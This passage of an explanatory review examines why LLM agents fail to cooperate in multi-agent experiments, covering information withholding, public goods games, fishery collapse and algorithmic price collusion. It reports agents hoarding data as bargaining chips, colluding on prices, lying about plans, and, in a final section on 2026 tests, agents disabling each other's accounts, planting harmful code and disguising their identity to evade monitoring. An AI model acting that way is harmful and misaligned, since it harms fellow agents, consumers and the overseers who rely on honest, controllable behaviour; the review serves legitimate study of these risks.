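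One possible explanation is that the automated requests overwhelmed the agents. At the start, an agent's two tasks require eight pieces, and it lacks about seven of them. Ten agents therefore generate about 72 requests in the first round, or about seven for each agent to answer. The software repeats unanswered requests and contacts more holders as the pieces spread. For o3-mini, messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3. A long record of past exchanges can by itself change a model's behaviour. In one social dilemma tested in *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round and 25% when it could see 80. Gemma-3-12B cooperated almost every time in both cases.

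Overload can't be the full explanation. Because o3-mini completed so few tasks, its total number of messages less than doubled. GPT-4.1-mini, the weakest model at baseline, completed five times as many tasks when software made the requests. When the number of agents doubled from ten to 20, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 79% to 73% of the ceiling, and o3 stayed at about 17% to 18%. Yadav and colleagues report that submission rates collapsed, which would seem to support the overload explanation, but they divided completed tasks by 400 to get the rates for 20 agents and used a different measure for ten. The drop in o3-mini's score remains unexplained.

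The task design also magnifies small lapses. If an agent needs four pieces and each request has a 76.5% chance of an answer, it gets all four only about 34% of the time. The odds improve if agents can repeat requests or if several agents hold the same piece, but a model that overlooks or refuses one request in four can still look very uncooperative when judged by its output.

### What the agents wrote about their choices

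Yadav and colleagues also searched the agents' "private_thoughts", a field that each turn's output had to include. They checked 8,807 of these entries for phrases such as "withhold", "bargaining chip" and "secure what I need first". They left out phrases such as "wait for", which could describe either a tactic or an ordinary delay.

| Model | Thoughts containing bargaining or withholding language | Market terms per 1,000 words |
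|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39.3% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.1% | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.7% | 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.3% | 1.4 |
| o3-mini | 0.1% | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.9 |

One o3 agent wrote that a piece "will be a great bargaining chip", although the rules did not call for bargaining. Gemini 2.5 Pro agents more often planned to answer their colleagues' requests first. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the models they call cooperation-limited failed deliberately.

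o3's reasoning text is at least consistent with its behaviour, but o3-mini's is not. o3-mini was among the least cooperative models in the automated-request test, yet only one in a thousand of its thoughts contained language about withholding help. These thoughts came from runs that averaged 27 tasks, far below the model's baseline of 103, so the researchers weren't reading only the runs that had gone well. Either o3-mini withheld help without writing about it, or it wasn't withholding help for advantage.

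The word counts are also crude. "Leverage" was one of the search terms, so an agent that planned to "leverage the directory" would count as a bargainer. Such false matches might explain some of the gap between 39.3% and zero, but could hardly explain all of it.

The agents also may not have acted on the reasons they wrote. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes that written reasoning should count as an explanation only if the conclusion causally depends on it. Researchers can test this by replacing a step with its negation and seeing whether the answer changes. Yadav and colleagues prescribed a format that puts the list of actions before the private thoughts. Because a language model writes its output in order, an agent that followed this format had already chosen its actions when it wrote its explanation. Reasoning models such as o3 also think before they answer, but the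 researchers were reading the private thoughts field, not that earlier reasoning.

The thoughts could still affect later rounds, because each agent saw its own past entries. A researcher could test this by changing "keep this piece as a bargaining chip" to "send this piece now" in an agent's memory and watching what it does next. Yadav and colleagues came closest to this test with a variant that deleted the past thoughts, the display of everyone's revenue and some public notices. The variant raised o3 only from 17% to 21% of the ceiling, so rereading its own plans to bargain wasn't the main reason o3 withheld help.

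In other experiments, models' reasoning text left out the real cause of a choice. In one case from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a user asked for an alternate history and described Woodrow Wilson as the world's first fascist dictator. The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. Its knowledge of the real Wilson had overridden the request, but its reasoning showed no sign of this. For such reasons, *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) recommends that researchers also infer a model's preferences from its choices, especially for closed models, whose full reasoning outsiders can't read.

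Researchers can also look inside the model. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's internal activity under prompts that differ only in whether they describe a generous or a selfish decision-maker. The model gave away 49.1% of its money under the generous prompt and 22.1% under the selfish one. The paper then tests whether the internal features it identified caused these choices. This method comes much closer to providing evidence of motive than a search for "leverage" does, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for o3.

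### Possible motives for refusing

If each transfer has no effect on later ones, an o3 agent that withholds a piece isn't strictly defecting, because it lowers *W* without raising its own *R*ᵢ. But the agents interact for 20 rounds, so one transfer could affect later ones.

If the other agents share only with those who offer something in return, a piece that only one agent holds is worth keeping, because once that agent sends a copy, others can get the piece from the recipient. Withholding could then increase the agent's own revenue, which would make it defection in the ordinary sense. All ten agents ran on the same model, so every o3 agent was dealing with other likely bargainers. Mixed teams would help settle whether withholding is strategic. An o3 agent among nine Gemini agents that shared everything freely would have little to gain from bargaining, so if it kept bargaining, that would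 look more like a habit. If an agent that always shared earned less than its nine o3 colleagues, withholding would have a real benefit.

Another possible motive is to stay ahead of the others. The prompt showed every agent a board of everyone's revenue, with its own line marked. Suppose an agent cares about its own revenue minus some fraction α of its nine colleagues' average revenue:

*v*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − α × (average of the other nine agents' revenues).

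Sending a colleague the last piece for a task raises that average by $10,000/9, or about $1,111, and so lowers *v*ᵢ by $1,111 × α. Withholding is a best response whenever α is above zero. A $1,000 bonus for the sender would outweigh this loss if α were below 0.9, so even a fairly competitive agent should respond to it.

Some models give up points to stay ahead of a peer. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had models choose how many points to give themselves and a peer. GPT-5-mini turned down 5 points because the peer would have received 7, and instead took 4 points with 2 for the peer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the same choice. The prompts described a competitive evaluation, so the results don't show that either model is competitive in general. But they are consistent with GPT-5-mini's improvement from 39% to 57% of the ceiling when Yadav and colleagues hid the revenue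 board, although losing its past thoughts and the public notices might explain some of that gain. o3 improved only slightly, which suggests that rivalry wasn't its main problem.

A model's competitiveness also depends on how the researcher frames the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote nothing about leverage in the simulated company, was the most competitive model in *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), where the prompt put the agents in competition. Without that prompt, models showed hardly any competitive behaviour. The lack of bargaining in the company is therefore evidence of how Gemini responds when told to cooperate, and may not carry over to other settings.

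The o3 agents may also have misunderstood the rules. Yadav and colleagues did not say in the prompt that a sender keeps its copy, and they described sending as a way to "transfer" information. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". If an agent expected to lose a piece by sending it, it had a sensible reason to hold on to it, and its failure to share would be a mundane result of an incomplete prompt. However, several of the other models shared freely under the same prompt, and an agent could have learned the rule by checking its holdings after its first transfer. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that senders keep their copies would test the explanation without changing any payoff.

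### Paying agents to share and telling them to

Percentage gains give a misleading picture of Yadav and colleagues' two remedies, the $1,000 bonus for sharing and the three-line protocol, because the models started from such different levels. For example, GPT-4.1-mini's 114% gain when the researchers hid the revenue board was a rise from 12 tasks to 25. The table shows the results as shares of the ceiling instead.

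| Model | Baseline | Bonus for sharing | Explicit protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 80% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 62% | 69% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 60% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 67% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 33% | 37% |
| o3 | 17% | 49% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 7% | 10% |

The bonus recovered about 39% of o3's lost output, and the protocol recovered about 17%. For GPT-5-mini, the bonus recovered about 47% and the protocol about 62%. With five runs per condition, the difference between the remedies is fairly clear for these two models. For o3-mini, the remedies did about equally well.

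The bonus is the best evidence that o3 failed partly because its agents were unwilling to help. It gave them no new skill, yet they nearly tripled their output, so they must have been able to send much more than they had been. But unwillingness doesn't explain the whole failure. With the bonus, an agent that cared only about its own revenue would answer every request. Since o3 reached 95% of the ceiling when software did the answering, purely self-interested o3 agents should have come close to that, but they answered only 69% of requests and completed 49% of the possible tasks. Something else was still limiting them, perhaps confusion about the rules, a habit of bargaining or difficulty keeping up with the requests.

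GPT-5-mini is even harder to classify. Yadav and colleagues count it among the models that failed to cooperate, based on the automated-request test. But when they discuss remedies, they group it with the models limited by competence, because the protocol helped it so much. Both descriptions have some support. However, the protocol doesn't test competence alone, because one of its three lines is an instruction to send what others request, and a model that had been unwilling to share might obey it. A researcher could separate the effects by running one version with only the lines about requesting and submitting, and another with only the line about sending.

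The effect of the bonus is also ambiguous, because announcing it draws attention to sharing and Yadav and colleagues tested only one amount. They report no run that combined the bonus with the protocol. If the combination brought o3 close to 95%, unclear instructions and weak incentives would explain nearly all of the loss, but if o3 stayed near 49%, the cause would have to be something neither remedy addresses.

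Most of the models that improved at all responded to both the protocol and the bonus, so the line between strategic and mundane failures is blurred for other models as well as o3 and GPT-5-mini. An engineer can act without settling the classification. The protocol takes three lines and made no model worse, so it's the obvious thing to try first. Adding a bonus makes sense if agents keep refusing requests that they clearly understand.

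### Solo baselines and hidden knowledge

A solo baseline approaches the problem from another side. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave 11 models 32 kinds of puzzle that one agent can solve with all the information. They then split the information between two copies of the model and measured the loss:

tax = (score of one agent with everything) − (score of two agents with half each).

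Two agents in conversation get several chances to revise an answer, so the researchers also let the solo agent review its work once. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score when working in pairs. The strongest models, which were newer than most of those in Yadav and colleagues' study, also did worse in pairs, but the drop was smaller.

In the failed conversations, agents asserted facts that neither of them had, didn't ask their partner for missing facts, answered before combining the two halves, or accepted a proposed answer without checking it. Adding an instruction to address each fault recovered a substantial part of the loss. These failures look mundane, since both agents wanted the same answer and some never asked for what they lacked. But the tax is only a difference between two scores, which shows that the puzzle wasn't too hard for the model and would be the same if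 an agent had refused to share. Sun and colleagues could distinguish the causes only by reading the conversations. The improvement from the added instructions doesn't rule out reluctance, because a prompt that orders agents to cooperate can fix that as well as carelessness.

A more direct check is to find out what an agent knows before judging what it shares. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) prompts each agent for a private answer, a public answer for the group, and the name of one document to share, if any. If the private and public answers differ, the agent knew or believed something that it didn't pass on. That rules out ignorance, but the agent might still have kept quiet because it doubted itself, wanted to agree with the majority, or had something to gain.

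People also withhold information without any motive. *Consilience* (2026) summarises research on "hidden profiles", in which each member of a group has a clue and the group can find the best choice only by combining the clues. Human groups spend much more time discussing what everyone already knows than what only one member knows, and they often choose wrongly. Agents may do the same, so failing to volunteer a fact is weak evidence of unwillingness, and ignoring a direct request for it is better evidence. On this question, Yadav and colleagues' experiment is more informative than most execution traces, in which other agents often never asked for the information.

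Training can also make agents disclose more. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), three models shared more of their private facts after training that rewarded useful information. Yet the rate of MAST's "information withholding" label hardly changed (18.5% and 18.7%). An agent can evidently share more facts overall and still leave out one that matters, so counting requests and answers is a better way to measure willingness than relying on the label.

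### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the simulated company with the leading models of late 2026. The nearest evidence is in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), which studied pairs of agents with separate tasks and no reward for helping each other. With 15 turns per task, GPT-6-Luna agents made changes that a colleague needed in 86% of tasks. With four turns, they never did, although they still completed 98% of their own tasks. Adding an instruction to help where possible, while keeping the four-turn limit, raised the rate of helping to 87%. The agents had therefore been able to help within four turns, but had put their own tasks first until they were told to help.

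## Whether payoffs predict what agents do when their interests conflict

Payoffs did not determine what the agents in Yadav and colleagues' simulated company would do, because the agents lost nothing by sharing. Game theory makes a definite prediction when helping others lowers an agent's own payoff. Researchers have tested such predictions on language models with games borrowed from economics, in which they set the payoffs and can count every choice. The games can show whether LLM agents defect or collude when doing so raises their payoff, and whether game theory predicts when they will. These questions are separate, because an agent that defected in every game, whatever the payoffs, would be a problem for its partners but would not be responding to incentives.

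### Four players with ten tokens each

Suppose four agents hold 10 tokens each and choose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among all four, including any who gave nothing. If agent *i* contributes *c*ᵢ, its payoff is

πᵢ = 10 − *c*ᵢ + 1.6 × (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄) / 4.

An agent that contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 1.6/4 = 0.4, a net loss of 0.6. The other three agents gain 0.4 each, so the group as a whole gains 0.6.

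| Agents who contribute all 10 | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each free rider |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – |
| 3 | 12 | 22 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 0 | – | 10 |

An agent gains 6 by switching from contributing everything to contributing nothing, whatever the others do. The only equilibrium of a single round is therefore for everyone to keep their tokens and get 10, although each would get 16 if they all contributed everything. Economists call this a public goods game, and it is in effect a Prisoner's Dilemma with more than two players.

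When the game is repeated, the prediction depends on whether the agents know which round is the last. If they do, selfish agents contribute nothing in that round. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they contribute nothing there either, and so on back to the first round. This argument is called backward induction. If another round is always possible, the threat of losing future cooperation may keep agents cooperating. Let δ be the weight an agent puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between the clinic's two suppliers, agents that share forever each get 2 per round, worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. If one withholds and the other never shares again, the first gets 3 once and then 0. Sharing is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/3. But withholding forever is also an equilibrium for any δ, so when δ ≥ 1/3 the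 theory allows both outcomes.

### Free riders and contributors

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a version with seven agents, 20 tokens each and 15 rounds. Each agent also chose between two groups every round. In one group, members could spend one token to give another member a token or to take three away. The agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation. The prompt explained the rules but gave no goal.

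| Model | Mean contribution out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% |

The reasoning models, in the last four rows, contributed less on average. The pattern is less clear than the paper's title suggests, since o3-mini at medium effort never free rode, and o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini each had only one run. All the models faced the same payoffs, so the payoffs can't explain why one kept nearly everything and another gave nearly everything away.

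Whether the agents understood the game matters for the generous models as well as the selfish ones. o1-mini correctly wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff where nobody could impose sanctions. Llama wrote that contributing everything would raise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. That reasoning is wrong by itself, because an agent gets back less than one token for each token it contributes, although Llama also mentioned possible rewards from others. Some of its cooperation may have been a mistake that happened to help the group. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the game's parameters and rewrote the prompt as a story, and both models behaved much as before. This shows that the behaviour is stable, but a short quiz on the rules would have tested understanding better.

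Newer models seem to defect more readily. *CoopEval* (Tewolde et al., 2026) put agents from six model families through the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game and two other social dilemmas. According to the summary in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), all the models defected when nothing in the rules supported cooperation. Binding contracts and mediators worked better than repeating the game or publishing reputations. A contract can penalize defection, so we would expect it to work on agents that respond to payoffs. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a review of 15 studies, reports a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. The prompts differed too much for the two results to establish a trend, but the difference between them is in the same direction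 as in the o1 results.

Changing payoffs alone doesn't always change agents' behavior much. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four agents running on different models play ten rounds of a public goods game with punishment. They varied the multiplier and whether agents could send a one-word message first.

| Multiplier | Return to the contributor per token | Contributed without messages | Contributed with messages |
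|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 48% | 71% |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 55% | 100% |

With four players and a multiplier of 4.0, a contributor gets its whole token back, so there is no longer a conflict of interest. Without communication, removing the conflict raised contributions by only seven percentage points. The increase was larger when the agents could also talk. At a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions, which would look like a success if nothing else were measured, but they cut the average payoff from 184 tokens to 128 because other agents exploited and punished those that announced good intentions.

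### A lake that empties in the first month

The best-known study of agents that overuse a shared resource is mostly evidence of poor arithmetic. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five agents a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately chose their catches, saw what everyone had taken, and talked. If fewer than 5 tons were left, the stock was lost. Otherwise the remaining fish doubled, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, 50 remain and the lake refills. Two other scenarios, about a pasture and a polluted river, used the same mathematics.

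The models date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 47%. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never did so, and several of those emptied the lake in the first month of every run.

This could be defection. A ton left in the lake becomes two, and one agent's equal share of that is 0.4 tons, the same return as in the four-player game above. If the other four agents are about to empty the lake, the fifth does best to take what it can, so it is an equilibrium for all five to do this. But agents that emptied the lake at once got only 20 tons each, when restraint would have brought each of them 120 over the year.

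Piatti and colleagues tested the models' understanding of the task with four sets of 150 problems. These covered the rules, the choice of a sustainable catch without discussion, and the calculation of how much the group could safely take. No model chose the sustainable catch more than 30% of the time. Scores on that test accounted for 92% of the variation between models in how long the resource lasted, and scores on the rules alone accounted for 69%. If skilled pursuit of self-interest had caused the collapses, models that reasoned better should have caused more of them, but they caused fewer. Better models also differ in other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that lack of skill caused the collapses, but it makes that the more likely explanation for most of them. If so, those collapses were mundane failures, even though they happened in a strategic setting.

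The most successful fix fits this explanation. The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory giving the largest sustainable catch and warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more. The resource then lasted four months longer on average. The researchers present the sentence as a form of moral reasoning, in which one asks what would happen if everybody did the same. But it also gives the agents the number they kept miscalculating, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

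Objectives did matter once the agents were competent. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33% when a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents that had been managing the resource. In one run, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

### Sellers that avoid undercutting each other

Pricing experiments offer stronger evidence of strategic behaviour because the researchers tested competence first. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. Each agent was told to maximise long-run profit, saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The agents could communicate only through prices, and neither knew that its rival was a language model.

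Before the main experiment, each candidate model had to price a product with no competitor. GPT-4 found the profit-maximising price in all three of its runs and four other models never found it, so only GPT-4 was used in the main experiment. The agents also answered correctly when asked whether undercutting a rival increases sales. The high prices in the main experiment therefore probably did not come from ignorance of how to compete.

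In a single period of this market, the equilibrium price is 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.92. The GPT-4 agents settled on prices well above 1.47 in 42 runs split between two prompts. With a newer model, GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79 in February 2026, about 71% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Both models' agents charged collusive prices without being told to. In an experiment with several products instead of one, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents divided the market between them.

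A seller might keep its price high because it fears a price war, and the agents' notes sometimes mentioned this fear. Fish and colleagues tested whether the notes affected prices. They returned the simulation to an earlier point, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much. The agents' written plans therefore influenced their choices, but the effect is too small to account for most of the gap above the competitive price. Nobody has yet tested o3's talk of bargaining chips in this way.

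The evidence that agents punished each other for low prices is weaker. In the runs with the higher prices, an agent lowered its price by about 0.10 for each 1.00 its rival had cut in the previous period. A seller that wasn't trying to punish its rival would also lower its price somewhat in this market, because its most profitable price falls when its rival's does. Such a small response also seems unlikely to deter a determined undercutter. When the researchers paired agents with different prompts, the agent whose prompt led to lower prices earned more than its rival, which did not cut its price enough to catch up.

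#### Patience, numbers and information

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used the theory of repeated games to predict when collusion should fail. Suppose colluding sellers each earn π꜀ per period, a seller that undercuts the other earns π_d once, and both earn π_n after collusion breaks down. By the same reasoning as for the clinic's suppliers, collusion can last if

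δ ≥ (π_d − π꜀) / (π_d − π_n).

Impatient sellers should therefore undercut. Sellers that can't see their rivals' past prices should also find collusion harder, since they can't tell who undercut. The agents ran on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers set the agents' patience by writing a longer or shorter horizon into the objective. In a preliminary check, the agents found both the monopoly price and the one-period equilibrium price to within 5%.

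| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| Two with unequal access to data | 7% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

The predictions about patience and data were correct, and collusion almost disappeared with five sellers, as standard theory suggests. But prices were higher with three sellers than with two, which doesn't fit a simple rule that more sellers means more competition. Mixing a larger and a smaller version of the model made little difference (21%), because the larger one led and the smaller one followed.

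Fish and colleagues had also tried, without success, to make their agents less patient by telling them that profit now is better than profit later. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the most similar prompt without that phrase, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often. Fish and colleagues didn't tell the agents how much better early profit was, whereas Keppo and colleagues changed the period over which agents were to maximise. Language models may respond to patience as theory predicts only when the prompt makes the time horizon obvious.

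#### The same market with different software

The way a company connects an agent to a market can affect prices as much as the market itself does. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper seller takes every customer and the competitive price is close to cost. Some agents saw the full history of both sellers' prices and named one price each period. They kept prices high when playing against copies of themselves. Others saw a summary of their past profits and, every 25 or 50 periods, gave a probability for each possible price. They drifted towards the competitive price.

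The game was the same in both cases, so its payoffs don't explain the difference. Bichler and colleagues point out that repeated-game theory allows either result but doesn't predict which one will occur. When they paired agents with different software, one often set a high price that the other learned to undercut slightly, and both earned more than they would have under full competition. The researchers conclude that a regulator who audits a pricing agent needs to examine how it receives information and sets prices, as well as its model and prompt.

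### Wording, roles and false rules

Changing a prompt's wording can change agents' behaviour a lot even when the payoffs stay the same. In Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment, the two prompts differed by only a few lines. Agents set prices near the monopoly level, and sometimes above it, when the prompt repeated that they should protect profits. When it instead mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, they set prices about halfway to that level. In a separate auction experiment, two bidders valued an item equally and the higher bidder paid its bid. Agents earned 11.5% of the item's value on average when reminded that low bids bring higher profits, and 0.6% when reminded that high bids win more often.

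An assigned role can have an even larger effect. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen, each with two possible actions. In 12 of the 53 scenarios they wrote, the equilibrium was for the industrialist to pollute and the others to allow it. In the other 41, it was for everyone to act for the environment. They varied whether the agents received a description of their character's motives and whether they saw the full table of payoffs. The models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

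Agents given the descriptions almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when they could also see the payoffs. When the descriptions were removed and the payoffs stayed visible, two Qwen models reached it in 65% to 90% of cases, but the Llama and Mistral models still did not.

The Qwen agents were probably not following their payoffs, even when they had no role to play. Removing the roles cut the larger Qwen model's rate of reaching equilibrium in the environmental scenarios from 96% to 17%. An agent that was calculating best responses should have done well in the environmental scenarios as well as the others. This one seems to have switched from green-sounding choices to selfish-sounding ones, and each habit matched the equilibrium only in some of the games.

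The small models might also have had trouble reading the payoffs. A table for four agents with two actions each has 16 rows and 64 numbers, and a model shown the table may not be able to find its best action. The payoffs can also conflict with the agent's role, since an agent playing an activist gets both from its instructions. If the researcher tells the agent to care about the environment but gives it a higher payoff for ignoring environmental harm, the agent has two conflicting objectives. An agent that follows its role description instead of the table may be doing what its principal would have wanted.

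Instructions can also bring out strategic behaviour that seemed to be missing. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had small open models play 30-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against programmed opponents, some generous and some exploitative. Ordinary chat models often kept cooperating with opponents that exploited them, while reasoning models tended to pursue the current round's payoff. After a brief reminder to maximise the total over all rounds, several of the reasoning models began to return cooperation and punish betrayal. Since they were already capable of this, their apparent selfishness was partly due to an unclear objective. Clarifying the instructions is a typical remedy for a mundane failure.

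Memories of other games can have the opposite effect. Madmoun and Lahlou had some groups first play a series of shorter games, most of which reward defection, and gave them lessons about each one, written by a stronger model. In the final public goods game, these groups earned 27% less than groups with no such history. Groups that played the same series but received bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully, earned 19% more than the groups with no history, so the written lessons caused the loss. One agent cited them when it defected in the first round of a longer game in which cooperation could have been worthwhile.

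In one study, the agents could not have understood the game because the researchers had misled them about it. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had agents build up industry and armies, attack their neighbours and draw on a shared biosphere whose loss would ruin everyone. They told the agents that green energy would regenerate the biosphere, but in the simulation it only slowed the damage. An agent that ran the biosphere down may have been following a sensible plan for the game as described to it, so the depletion is weak evidence about its motives.

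The lying is more informative because it concerned the agents' own plans. Agents could announce whom they meant to attack, and they misled each other even without permission to lie. Permission mostly added bluffs and diversions and had less effect on direct betrayals. Telling agents how much of the biosphere was left reduced both depletion and lying, so at least some of the conflict depended on what they knew. If a lie is any attack that didn't match an announcement, an agent that changed its mind would also count as lying. A test of strategic deception would vary how much an agent gained by misleading its neighbours and measure whether lying increased with the gain.

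### Whether behavioural models predict better

People depart from equilibrium in regular ways, which economists have modelled with, among other things, level-*k* reasoning. In the beauty contest game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players choose without thinking about the others, and average 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33, a level-2 player picks 22, and so on towards the equilibrium of 0. People in the original experiments averaged about 37. Leading LLMs in a 2025 study averaged about 18, which suggests two or three steps of reasoning.

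Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that language models use a fixed number of steps of strategic reasoning, learned in training, and do not change it during a game. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in a ten-round public goods game with the same 0.4 return per token as above. People start by contributing about half their tokens and give less as they see others free riding, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts, but they did not defect in the last round even when the prompt identified it. They seem to have recognised the type of game without working through its rounds.

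This describes Qwen 2.5 better than equilibrium does, but it may not hold for other models. Teo also cites a 2026 benchmark of 25 models in 38 games, in which models did switch to defecting in the final round and cooperation rates varied 48-fold between models.

A broader theory in Teo's review fits the evidence less well. According to this theory, people choose the textbook solution adjusted for their limited ability to calculate, while language models give the textbook solution unadjusted because it is in their training data. That would explain why models come closer than people to the equilibrium of the beauty contest. But the textbook solution to a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect, and by the review's own figure, GPT-3.5 cooperates far more often than people do. The theory also does not obviously explain why two sentences in a prompt would move prices halfway to the monopoly level.

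Narrower models have done better. Bichler and colleagues had some agents give probabilities for prices, and wrote a simple algorithm to imitate them. It mostly keeps its previous probabilities, shifts weight towards prices that have recently been profitable, and rarely tries higher ones. These tendencies explain why the agents drift towards competitive prices when they face copies of themselves, and why they profit by undercutting slower algorithms. But the algorithm was built for one kind of deployment, and agents in the same study that named a single price behaved quite differently.

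Equilibrium can be more useful than researchers allow if they calculate it from the payoffs they set. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to request a unit of a limited resource. An agent gained a point for requesting when there was enough or holding back when there wasn't, and otherwise lost a point. Smaller models overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds and larger ones in 72.5%. Agents that requested at random, with average demand equal to capacity, would overload it far less often, in 25.9% of rounds with three agents and one unit.

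But self-interested agents would not follow that rule. With three agents and one unit, suppose the other two each request half the time. Requesting succeeds if neither of them requests, which has probability 1/4, and holding back succeeds if both request, which also has probability 1/4. It is therefore an equilibrium for all three to request half the time, and this overloads the system in half of all rounds. The smaller models came close to this figure, though they also played versions with other numbers of agents and units. Much of their apparent incompetence may be the result of the scoring. The larger models did worse than this equilibrium, perhaps because they reasoned alike from the same history and so requested at the same time. The runs also differed in ways other than model size, so size may not be the cause.

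Equilibrium models have therefore been best at predicting the direction of a change in behavior. When the agents had shown that they could do the task and the prompt stated the incentive plainly, shorter horizons and less information about rivals weakened collusion, as theory predicted. In *CoopEval*, contracts made defectors cooperate. These results show that some LLM agents fail strategically when doing so raises their payoff. Equilibrium models are worse at predicting amounts. A company could not have used them to predict whether its agent would contribute 5 tokens or 19, or charge a price near cost or near the monopoly level. Anyone who used them to interpret the early fishery experiments would have mistaken bad arithmetic for greed.

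Behavioural models fit particular agents more closely, but so far only after someone has observed how those agents play. A company that wants to let an agent set prices would do better to test it against likely rivals, with the exact prompt and software it plans to deploy, and to use game theory to choose which conditions to vary.

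## Conflict and collusion among agents in the tests and incidents of 2026

Agents with access to real software have more options than agents in a pricing game, which can do little except name a price. In 2026, some agents with this access locked other agents out of shared computers, made up price quotes and helped agents they should never have contacted. Anderson, the research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, the charity that published Hammond and colleagues' survey of multi-agent risks, discussed several of these cases in an August post, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Anderson argues that developers face difficult trade-offs because training that prevents one kind of failure can encourage another.

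### Three assignments for one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict that began with mismatched instructions. The researchers started three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. They asked each copy to rewrite the same program in a new programming language, but gave each a different one, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. The program ran on a fourth machine that all three could change, and no copy knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers based the test on behaviour they had seen in real use, and did 120 four-hour runs for each model they tested.

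With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and planted harmful code that appeared to come from a different agent. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring would leave it alone.

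Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. In some, one agent shut the others out by force, and in others all but one gave up. A truce required all three agents to agree. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement, while 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. That figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some runs one agent locked the others out before restoring their access.

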